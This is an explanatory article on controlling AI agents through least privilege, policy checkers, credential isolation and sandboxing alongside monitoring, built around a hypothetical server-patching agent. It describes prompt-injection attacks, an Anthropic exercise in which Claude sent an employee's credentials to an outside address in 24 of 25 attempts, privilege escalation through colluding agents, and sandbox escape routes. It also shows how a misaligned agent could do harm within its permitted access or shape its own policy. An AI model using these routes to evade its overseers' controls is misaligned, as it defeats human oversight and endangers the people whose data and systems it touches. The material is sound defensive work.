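# Least privilege and sandboxing alongside monitoring in the control of AI agents

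## What is the difference between restricting an AI agent and monitoring it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a browser, a shell (a program that takes typed commands) or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Companies use agents to write and test software and to maintain the machines it runs on, and agents need access to those machines to do this work. An agent with that access can cause harm if it misreads its situation, follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a file, or works towards something its operators never wanted.

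Operators can restrict an AI agent by removing or narrowing its means of doing harm before it starts. They can also monitor it by having a person or program watch its actions and step in when one looks wrong. Restriction and monitoring fail in different ways, so anyone deciding whether an agent is safe to run needs to distinguish between them.

### An agent that patches servers

Suppose a company uses an agent to patch the servers its customers use, which means installing software updates that fix faults, often security holes. Every night the agent reads the notices of new faults, works out which servers have them, installs the updates, rewrites any company code that an update breaks, and restarts the services. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous version from a backup. The agent therefore has access to the code and the backups. It also has access to customer data, because the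 customer database runs on the same servers, though nobody decided that it needed this access.

A privileged agent is one whose access would let it do serious damage. It could, for example, take the servers down, send customer records to a stranger, or wipe the database and its backups. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. This grows with the agent's access and abilities but does not depend on its intentions, so a well-behaved agent has the same blast radius as an equally capable treacherous one with the same permissions.

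Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in which the company's engineers describe how they limit their own agents, divides the risk of a deployment along this line, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as models gain abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now treat that access as routine.

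AI control refers to safeguards meant to keep harm low even if the model is trying to cause it. Designers assume the patching agent is hostile, even if they don't believe it is. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards would hold if the model acted against its operators. For the patching agent, a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) might work in a copy of the company's network, play an agent that wants to leak the customer records, and try the best plans they can find with every safeguard switched on.

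Such a test usually supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. An argument from control holds that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome given the measures around it, and it assumes that the model pursues its best available strategy for causing one. An argument from trustworthiness holds that the system could do the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Six months of clean patches are some evidence of trustworthiness but very little evidence of control, because an agent that never tries to cause harm never tests the safeguards.

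Restrictions and monitoring are both control measures. A restriction is a preventive control, a safeguard that makes an action impossible or harder, whatever the agent intends. Monitoring means judging an agent's actions or reasoning as they happen, in order to flag or stop harmful ones. The monitor is often a second language model, since few companies could pay people to read every command. Auditing means reviewing an agent's work or records afterward, as when an engineer checks a sample of last week's patches.

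### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

The term "preventive" comes from ordinary computer security. *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27002, classifies safeguards by when they act. Preventive controls are meant to stop an incident from happening, detective controls act when one happens, and corrective controls act afterwards. The standard classifies access control, privileged access rights and the separation of networks as preventive, logging as detective, and backup as corrective.

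The table applies this scheme to the patching agent. Some classifications are judgement calls, because the standard has no entry for one language model monitoring another and lets organisations assign the classes differently to suit their circumstances.

| Measure | What it is | For the patching agent | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Rules on what the agent may read, change or run | It may install updates and restart services, but may not read customer records | Preventive |
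| Sandbox | An isolated environment that restricts what the code run in it can read, change and contact | It tests its code changes on a copy that holds no customer data | Preventive |
| Egress control | A restriction on the network destinations and services that a sandbox can reach | The sandbox can reach the update servers and no other address | Preventive |
| Credential isolation | Letting an agent use a service without ever holding the password, key or token for it | A separate program adds the server password to requests that the rules allow | Preventive |
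| Approval gate | A point at which an action waits for a person, a rule or another model to allow it | The deletion of a backup waits for an engineer | Preventive if a fixed rule decides; mixed if a person or a model does |
| Logs | Records of what the agent did and when | Every command goes into a record on another machine | Detective |
| Monitor | A person or model that judges actions as they happen | A second model reads each command and can raise an alarm or halt the run | Detective and corrective; also preventive if it rules before the command runs |
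| Audit | A review of work or records after the fact | An engineer checks a sample of finished patches | Detective |
| Recovery | Restoring systems and withdrawing access | Engineers restore the database and cancel the agent's permissions | Corrective |

The standard lists monitoring as both detective and corrective, because an alarm is of little use unless somebody responds to it. In the audit row, an engineer who reads the agent's patches is looking for harm that has already happened, which is closer to log analysis. The standard classes an independent review of a company's security as preventive and corrective, but that review examines the safeguards themselves.

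The approval gate is the case most likely to mislead, because it looks like a restriction: the action waits for an answer. Whether it works like one depends on who or what gives the answer. A fixed rule, such as "no deletion of any backup less than thirty days old", gives the same answer every time. If another model gives the answer, it has to read the request and decide whether it looks harmful, so the gate is a monitor that can block actions. A person who approves requests is in much the same position, and has limited patience.

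Anthropic runs a gate of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent, where an "auto mode" decides on some actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the gate catches roughly 83% of what it calls overeager behaviours before they execute, so about one in six still get through. The gate is useful, but it misses some cases, as a monitor does. An evaluator who listed it under both "approval gates" and "monitoring" would be counting one safeguard twice.

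### Three principles from 1975

Most of the thinking behind restrictions predates AI agents by half a century. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers shared by many people who should not all have the same authority. In their example, an airline reservation clerk may book a seat but perhaps should not be able to print the whole passenger list. They thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. That description fits the patching agent rather well, because the company has given it an account and it has no need to break in. Three of the eight principles apply most directly to it.

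Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, not just from malice. They noted that it also helps with auditing, because there are fewer programs to examine when a privilege may have been misused. For example, if only the patching agent and two engineers can access the backups, an inquiry into a missing backup can start with those three.

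Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The patching agent does only maintenance, so exempting maintenance from these checks would leave all of its actions unchecked.

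Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone's operating system checks an app's requests at a fixed boundary between the app and the services it uses. An agent may have no such boundary. If it operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes, a rule about clicks cannot distinguish reading a server's status page from opening a customer's file. Whoever writes the rule has to find a level where the difference is visible, and one candidate is the web requests that the clicks produce.

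Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock requiring two keys is safer than a lock requiring one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. For example, the patching agent might be able to propose deleting an old backup, but an engineer would have to release the deletion. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls this idea "segregation of duties". It includes initiating, approving and executing a change among the duties that a company may need to separate, and adds that designers should consider collusion.

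Even without collusion between agents, two keys held by copies of the same model may be less separate than they look, because a misleading document that fools one copy may well fool the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered relying on a trustworthy record of any break-in instead of strong prevention. They compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but cannot hide the damage. They reported that computer systems rarely used this approach, because damage inside a computer is seldom physical and a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the records of it. The modern standard addresses this problem with a rule that users with privileged access should not have permission to delete or switch off the logs of their own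 activity.

The patching agent may well have administrator's rights on the server that keeps its logs, and it certainly has access to the backups. In the company's original setup, the agent could therefore damage both the main detective control (the logs) and the main corrective control (the backups). Only preventive controls can protect them, such as a log server the agent cannot write to and backups it cannot delete.

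### Intent, and access the task requires

A permission check compares a request with a list of what the agent may do. If the patching agent has no right to read customer records, the database rejects the request whether the model misread its instructions, followed a planted instruction or meant to steal the data, so nobody has to work out which happened. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials, noting that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker.

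Monitoring is harder than restricting because the same command can be legitimate or harmful depending on the context. An engineer might copy a database as a backup before a large update, and a thief might use the identical command to steal it. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to consider the task, the copy's destination and perhaps the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee unknowingly passed Claude a harmful instruction, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences rely on the user's intent, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations work in such a situation.

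Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish restricting an agent from monitoring it by the guarantees each provides. Training a model never to do something gives a statistical assurance, which depends on the inputs the model receives. They imagine a checker that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. A fixed rule has no such failure rate, at least while the software that enforces it is sound.

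Saltzer and Schroeder warned that it is very hard to prove the absence of any unauthorised use, because the proof has to anticipate every threat, and that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can create false confidence in the system as a whole. Restriction also requires judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, that patching does not require customer records. Restriction lets a person make that decision earlier and more calmly, by considering a kind of access in general instead of one command at two in the morning. If that person gets it wrong, the system will consistently enforce the mistaken rule.

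Even a correctly designed and enforced restriction cannot stop harm done with access that the task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a gate that either allows or denies access, and give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload its finished work. The gate has to allow access to the key. The company wants the agent to use the key only for the upload, but a gate of this kind has no way to express that limit.

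Information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where it goes, would come closer, but nobody yet knows how to track labels precisely through a language model. For now, the only safe assumption is that a model's output carries the labels of all its input, so every piece of data soon carries every label. Anthropic met a practical version of this problem when data left one of its products through a network destination the product needed to function, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Its engineers now think of approving a destination as allowing an agent to do everything it can do there.

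The company in the example can remove the patching agent's access to customer records without losing anything, and it can require a second approval before the agent deletes backups, which adds a short delay. It cannot remove the agent's permission to change software on production servers, because the agent needs that permission to install patches. If a patch quietly opens a security hole, the permission system still allows it, because an authorised agent is installing an authorised kind of file on an authorised machine. A person or a model has to read the patch to find the hole.

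## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

The company in the example can quickly decide that its patching agent does not need customer records. To enforce that decision, it needs a rule that software can apply and that nothing the model writes can override. Most designs apply the rule at the tool call, the structured message in which a model names a tool and fills in its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks every tool call, because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through these calls. A tool name with a few typed arguments is also much easier to check than several pages of reasoning.

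### One tool call, from request to execution

Suppose the agent has read tonight's notices and tries to update an encryption library on a server called web-14. The model writes a request for the tool `install_update`, with "web-14" as the server and the new version of the library as the package. The model cannot run the tool itself, so its request goes to a policy checker, an ordinary program outside the model, which handles it in five steps.

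1. The checker establishes which agent is asking. It reads the identity from the session that the company opened for the agent and ignores any name in the request, because the model wrote the request.
2. It loads the policy for that agent and tonight's task.
3. It finds the rules about `install_update` and compares the server and the package with their conditions.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person.
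5. If it allows the call, a program that holds the server's password installs the update and returns the output to the model.

A short policy for the patching agent might look like this:

```
agent:    patch-agent
expires:  06:00

hold    delete_backup     always (an engineer decides)
allow   read_notices      always
allow   install_update    if the server is on tonight's list
                          and the package is in the vendor's repository
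allow   restart_service   if the server is on tonight's list
allow   restore_version   if the server is on tonight's list
                          and it ran that version yesterday
block   everything else, and return the reason
```

The last line matters most because it makes the checker block any request the policy has no rule for, such as reading the customer database. Progent has the same default. It applies its "forbid" rules first, then its "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It then returns the reason to the agent with a suggestion to try another tool, so one blocked call doesn't have to end the night's work.

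The conditions on arguments are also needed, because without them the agent could install anything on any server. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. The program receives a token, a string of characters that gives it access, and the token carries "scopes" such as permission to send email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises this standard because a scope permits a kind of operation regardless of its details. A token that permits bank transfers permits transfers to anyone, and the bank cannot tell which transfer the user wanted.

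Toolkits for building agents often have a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common ones (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they do not check each call and its arguments before running it. A company that relies on those defaults has completed step 2 but skipped step 3.

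An agent can have too much access even when its tools and their arguments are restricted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also covers the data that a tool returns to the model and the authority that an agent passes on to its helpers. The sample policy restricts neither. If a restarted service prints customers' email addresses in its start-up log, the patching agent will read them, although no rule gave it access to customer data.

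Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. An agent summarising an email, for example, does not need to see a tool for sending one. In their scheme, a risky tool appears only when it lies on a shortest path to the goal and a trusted source, such as the user, has confirmed a required fact, such as the recipient. They tested seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, and on their own benchmark the scheme eliminated planted attempts to use the hidden tools. They also report that the defence fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation, and that it does not prevent misuse of a tool that is legitimately available.

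The expiry time in the sample policy guards against permissions that outlast their purpose, which a call-by-call check can miss. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal for as long as a permission exists. If an engineer grants the agent access to a second database for one repair and nobody withdraws it, the checker will correctly approve calls to that database for months.

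### Who should write the policy?

An administrator knows the company's systems and legal duties but writes the access policy long before any particular task exists, so it is easy to grant everything the agent's role might ever need. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes this as typical of company agents, which receive a fixed set of credentials when they are configured and hold all of them during every task. A patching agent set up this way could restore databases even on nights when it only had to update a web server.

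Administrators are better placed to set limits that apply across tasks. Progent lets an organisation write general rules that the checker applies before any rule for the task, and a call that a general rule forbids stays forbidden even if the task policy allows it. "No agent reads the payroll" is a good general rule because administrators can write it without knowing what the agent's task will be.

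A developer who builds the tools knows what their arguments mean and can write tighter conditions. This works well for phone apps because an app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions in advance. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose the right to comment. The permissions depend on what the user asks for, so a developer can't write them in advance.

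Hand-written rules also contain mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people will make errors even with Progent's checking tools. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to automate some of the writing. Their system groups tools by the OAuth scopes that cover them and treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. It then calculates the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve any that are missing. When they applied the calculation to real connectors between AI assistants and other services, they found six with more access than they needed.

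The smallest set of permissions may not be unique, however. Suppose the patching agent can learn which version a server runs either by reading the whole configuration folder or by querying an administrative interface. Either permission is enough, but each exposes something the other does not. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this problem and points out that MiniScope settles such choices by assigning costs but does not discuss whether there is a single best answer. It also notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose low-privilege tools, discards test cases where the comparison is ambiguous. Someone still has to judge which exposure is worse for the company.

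The remaining option is to have a model read the task and write a policy for it. In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy model at first allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for those steps. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate reason for more access and the malicious one reached the agent as text that a tool returned.

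Progent handles this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that every call the new policy P′ allows was already allowed. If so, the update takes effect automatically. If not, it counts as an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, whatever update the policy model proposes. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark described below, only 6% of updates needed approval.

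The solver can detect an expansion but cannot determine whether it is justified. A notice about a new fault might be accurate, and the fix might need a change to the customer table, or an attacker might have written the notice to get the table opened. Whoever approves the expansion has to know which is true. The first policy can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that proprietary language models chose the minimal permissions correctly 70–83% of the time, while open-source models did so 20–34% of the time.

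Administrators, developers, and models make different mistakes when they write access policies, so it makes sense to combine their policies. The administrator sets limits that no task can exceed, the developer defines tools with arguments worth checking, and a model narrows the remaining access to fit the current task. If the model's policy is too generous, the administrator's limits still hold.

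### Shells and browsers

A policy can only restrict what is visible in the tool call. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a permission system for Pi, an open-source coding agent with four tools. The tools for reading, writing and editing files each take a file path, which a checker can compare with a list of permitted folders. The fourth tool takes a shell command as a single free-form string and runs it.

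That string can be a harmless request to list a folder or a program that does anything the agent's account permits. The permission system for Pi recognises some simple commands for reading and searching files. To judge an arbitrary program, though, a checker would have to predict what the program will do, and no checker can do this reliably for every program. A list of forbidden commands helps little, because a shell can do most things in several ways.

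The patching company can deal with part of this by taking the shell away. On the production servers, the agent can do the routine work with `install_update` and `restart_service`, so it doesn't need free-form commands. The shell is harder to remove when the agent has to rewrite code that an update broke, because it has to run the code to test the repair. It can do that in a sandbox that contains nothing worth stealing, and submit the finished change through a narrow tool.

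Browsers have the same problem with clicks, so Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a browser-agent sandbox that checks the web requests the clicks produce. The website's developers must supply information about what their requests mean, and researchers do not yet know how to derive rules for these requests automatically from a user's task. Progent handles only text, so it cannot restrict an agent that works by clicking on a screen.

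Calls to even a well-defined tool may bypass the checker. Progent can run without changes to the agent's code as a proxy, a separate program that relays traffic between the agent and its tools. But calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy. To cover those tools, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's code. An evaluator should therefore ask for a list of the tools the checker doesn't cover, along with the policy for the rest.

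### Permissions that combine

Suppose the company also runs a support agent that can read customer records and write to the internal ticket system, but cannot publish anything. The patching agent reads those tickets for reports of faults and can post to the company's public status page. Each agent's permissions look reasonable on their own, but together they allow customer data to reach the public internet without either agent breaking a rule.

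*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two versions of this problem from Android security. Two programs may collude by pooling their permissions, or a program without a permission may get one that has it to act on its behalf. Security engineers call the program that acts in the second case a confused deputy, and it can be honest. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* attributes the confused deputy problem to treating the naming of an action as authority to perform it. The deputy acts on a request using its own authority, and nobody checks the requester's authority.

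In Ji and colleagues' example, a household has one agent that searches the web and another that controls the front-door lock. The search agent comes from an outside supplier and has no access to the lock, but it can send messages to the lock agent. If it asks the lock agent to open the door, a checker that looks only at the last call will allow it, because the lock agent is permitted to unlock doors.

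Their system, SEAgent, instead records the path that led to each call. It uses mandatory access control, which means that a central policy binds every program and no agent can waive it. The operator labels each tool by what it acts on and how sensitive it is, and each agent by whether it comes from a verified source. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool labeled above low sensitivity, no matter how many intermediaries are involved. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches, so the operator has to write rules that cover every path that should be blocked.

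The evidence for this part of SEAgent is limited. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they worked through a single case. They also measured how well teams of agents performed ordinary tasks under SEAgent, but left out the labels and policy enforcement because the tools were simulated. The results do not show how often rules about paths would obstruct honest agents that need to cooperate.

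A company can also look for dangerous combinations of permissions before it runs any agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing at the design stage how permissions spread over several agents might combine, so that the company can redesign the worst cases or add an approval gate. Noyan lists prohibited combinations as one source of a policy. For example, a policy might forbid any agent to have access to both customer records and a public channel during the same task. To catch the support and patching agents, the company would have to apply that rule to everything the two agents can reach through each other.

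Helpers that an agent creates for itself are easier to control because the system knows where they came from. *Authority Is Not a String* sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so an instruction planted in a project file comes too late to raise it. When the agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the helper should get, and the helper can use only the part that falls within the limit.

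### What the tests measured

AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark in this group, gives an agent 97 tasks in settings such as banking, travel booking and office work. The testers hide instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, then record how often the agent follows them and how often it completes the user's task. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* to test AgentSandbox, a design that gives each task to a temporary agent with only the personal data it needs.

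| System | Attack success without → with | Task completion, no attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Reported as comparable |
| AgentSandbox, AgentDojo | 44.35% → 4.34% | 83.81% → 82.00% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% → 0% | 72.97% → 68.29%, on a different benchmark (API-Bank) |

The main tests of Progent and AgentSandbox used gpt-4o, a 2024 model. ASB is a second benchmark of planted instructions. The figure for the undefended agent in the AgentSandbox tests is the average of the four attack rates in Zhang and colleagues' table. In their text, they instead report 58.84%, which is the average for tasks completed under attack.

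Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which the approver accepted every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. This disabled the solver's main protection, so the low rate was mostly due to the policy model, which was seldom misled by the planted text. The first policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%, and having a person review every policy and expansion reduced it to zero.

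Newer models resist more of this kind of attack on their own, so a policy adds less protection. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 6.8% of the planted instructions with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. A test on an old model can therefore overstate how much a policy would protect a current one.

A policy that ignores arguments does noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that removes whole tools before the task starts. Attack success fell to 8.90%, but completion of ordinary tasks dropped to 71.24%, because the filter also removed tools the agent turned out to need.

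SEAgent's perfect score depends on its labels. In one set of tests it blocked two harmless tasks in which the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also expose the agent to attacks the rule is meant to block. SEAgent also reduced task completion more on some tasks than on average. On API-Bank tasks that needed two tools, correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

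Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay the system added (1–7%) and how often it would interrupt the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. They did not measure attack success, so MiniScope's results cannot be listed with the others in the table.

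All the attack figures in the table come from tests in which outsiders planted instructions. Shi and colleagues assume a benign user and an attacker who controls only the data that tools return. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is benign, and Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not exceed their privileges unless outside input prompts them to. The last two assumptions do not hold for a misaligned agent.

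Part of the result still applies to a misaligned agent, because the checker works the same way whatever the agent intends, but the percentages do not. A planted instruction usually calls for something unrelated to the task, such as a payment to a stranger during a flight booking, so a policy written for the task stops it. A misaligned agent can choose harm that fits the task. For example, an old package with a known security hole would meet every condition in the sample policy if it came from the vendor's own repository. Shi and colleagues explicitly say that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs.

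A misaligned agent might also influence its own policy. MiniScope calculates permissions from a plan that the agent submits, and in Progent's main tests gpt-4o was both the agent and the author of the policy. Using the same model for both roles is reasonable when the threat comes from outsiders, but a second copy of the model is a poor choice to write the policy if the model itself is the threat.

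MiniScope comes closest to the assumptions of a control evaluation. Zhu and colleagues let the adversary choose the model in their formal definition of security, and they call the system secure if, at every step, the user has already granted the permissions for every call that goes through. That guarantee covers a hostile model as well as a deceived one, provided that the checker works and the services behave as specified. But it is only as fine-grained as the permission scopes, so an agent with permission to send email can send any email. None of these benchmarks measures the worst that a hostile agent could do with the calls its policy permits, which a control evaluation needs to establish.

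### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A policy checker is of little use if the agent can bypass it. An agent that holds the server's password can write a few lines of code that contact the server directly, without making the tool call that the checker inspects. Credential isolation prevents this by keeping the password from the agent.

In one possible setup for the patching agent, the password stays in an encrypted store, called a keychain, on the machine that runs the sandbox (the host). At the start of the night, the host gives the sandbox a token that identifies this session, covers only tonight's servers and expires at six in the morning. The agent sends its request, with the token attached, to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the token and the policy, adds the real password, and forwards the request to the server. Only the server's answer comes back to the agent.

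Several existing systems use parts of this design. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that the user's permissions cover. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the credentials in the host's keychain. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), which gets a token with reduced rights for each session. Anthropic later added a proxy that blocks requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API unless they carry the session's token, so a key from someone else's account no longer works there.

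A thief can do less with a short-lived token. *Beyond OAuth* notes that anyone who obtains an ordinary token can do everything it permits. If the patching agent's token leaks at three in the morning, it works for three more hours on a handful of servers. A leaked administrator's password works everywhere until somebody notices the leak.

Separate revocation also helps when the company needs to stop the agent quickly. In Cowork, the session token can be cancelled without cancelling the user's own access. If the patching agent shared an engineer's password, the company would have to lock the engineer out to stop the agent, probably when it most needed the engineer. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends a managed identity for each agent, with permissions based on its role. Anthropic has not yet settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as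 an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions, but it suspects the answer is some of each.

An agent that never holds a credential cannot leak it, but it can still misuse the service it unlocks. The patching agent never sees the server's password, yet it can ask the proxy to install a bad update, and the proxy will add the password if the policy allows the call. Credential isolation therefore needs a tight policy. The policy also depends on the isolation, because an agent that held the password could bypass the proxy.

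An agent that can read credentials can be tricked into leaking them. In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file that held the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts.

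All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Claude was following instructions and showed no sign of a hidden aim. The exercise is still closer to a misaligned agent than the benchmarks are, because in nearly every attempt the model tried to send the credentials away and its own judgement did not prevent this.

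The model's own defences had no attack to detect because the instruction came from the user. A policy that another model wrote from the user's request might well have failed for the same reason. Progent and AgentSandbox both treat that request as trustworthy, and this one asked for the credentials file. Restrictions that do not depend on the request would have worked. Claude could not have sent the file if the sandbox had prevented it from opening the file or if egress control had blocked the outside address.

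## What can a sandbox contain, and what can it not?

Limits on which files and network addresses a program can access would have stopped the leak in Anthropic's exercise. They also apply to programs that a policy checker cannot evaluate. The patching agent runs such a program whenever it tests code it has repaired.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, recommends putting the limits in the operating system because once a tool call has started another program, the application that allowed the call can no longer see or control that program. Operating system limits still apply to the program and to anything it starts.

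### Four kinds of isolation

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request or rejects it. Because the kernel controls the whole machine, code that exploits a serious kernel flaw can take over the machine. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code inside can reach.

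An operating-system process sandbox is the lightest kind. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, but the kernel restricts what they can do, for example by letting them write only in one folder. The commands share the host's kernel and, depending on the rules, many of its files. Code can escape if the rules have a gap or if it can reach a flaw in the kernel. The developers of gVisor, a competing design, describe code in such a sandbox as one system call away from taking over the host. They have an interest in the comparison, but they correctly identify the shared kernel as the weak point.

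A container gives the code its own view of the machine, with separate files, network and list of running programs. But it still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let the code escape. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent" and lists the settings for a hardened one, which remove special privileges, make the system files read-only, and cut off the network. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and operators can block more.

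gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host. If code inside asks for its process number, gVisor answers from its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. gVisor passes no system call straight through. When it needs something from the host, it makes a call of its own from a short permitted list. To get out, code would need to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

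A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor keeps that system (the guest) apart from the machine it runs on (the host). Code that exploits the guest's kernel gains control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To control the host as well, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

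| Kind | What it shares with the host | What must fail for code to get out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | The rules, or the host's kernel | Very low |
| Container | Kernel | The settings, or the host's kernel | Low |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel, which only gVisor calls | gVisor and the host's kernel | Almost none for calculation; up to 200 times slower for some work with many files |
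| Virtual machine | Physical hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor or its imitation devices | High, though Firecracker, a minimal version, starts in under 125 milliseconds |

The order is only a rough guide, since a process sandbox with strict rules can be stronger than a container with loose ones. gVisor's *Security Model* also disputes that virtual machines are always safer, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call and just as exploitable. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine removes side channels, which let code learn about other programs from the behaviour of the processor they share. Side channels need fixes in the hardware or the host's kernel.

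Some coding agents run without a sandbox by default. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenCode relies on permission rules alone. Pi has no built-in sandbox, though users can add one, and Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. An evaluator therefore has to check which kind of sandbox an agent uses, if any, and whether it is on.

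### Files, network and shared services

A sandbox can be hard to escape and still let the agent do a great deal of damage. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), rates isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the host and the network. AISI uses this scheme to choose sandboxes for testing dangerous capabilities and recommends virtual machines for the riskiest tests.

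File limits restrict what the agent can read, change and delete. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only in the current project folder by default, but can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders. NVIDIA treats a block on writing outside the project as mandatory and a block on reading outside it as recommended. For the patching agent, the block on reading matters more than that ranking suggests, because the worst outcome for the company's customers is a leak.

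The project folder also needs limits. It may hold configuration files that tell the agent's software which commands to run automatically, and those commands often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends blocking any change the agent makes to these files, even if the user approves it. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only inside an otherwise writable project.

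File and network limits depend on each other. An agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and without file limits it may be able to change system settings to give itself network access. Anthropic's guidance on sandboxing therefore requires both limits.

Egress control can be weak even with a list of approved addresses. One common method is a setting that tells programs to send their traffic through a proxy, which checks each address against the list. Most programs follow this setting, but some non-malicious ones ignore it and connect directly. A stronger method gives the container no network, only a single channel to a proxy on the host.

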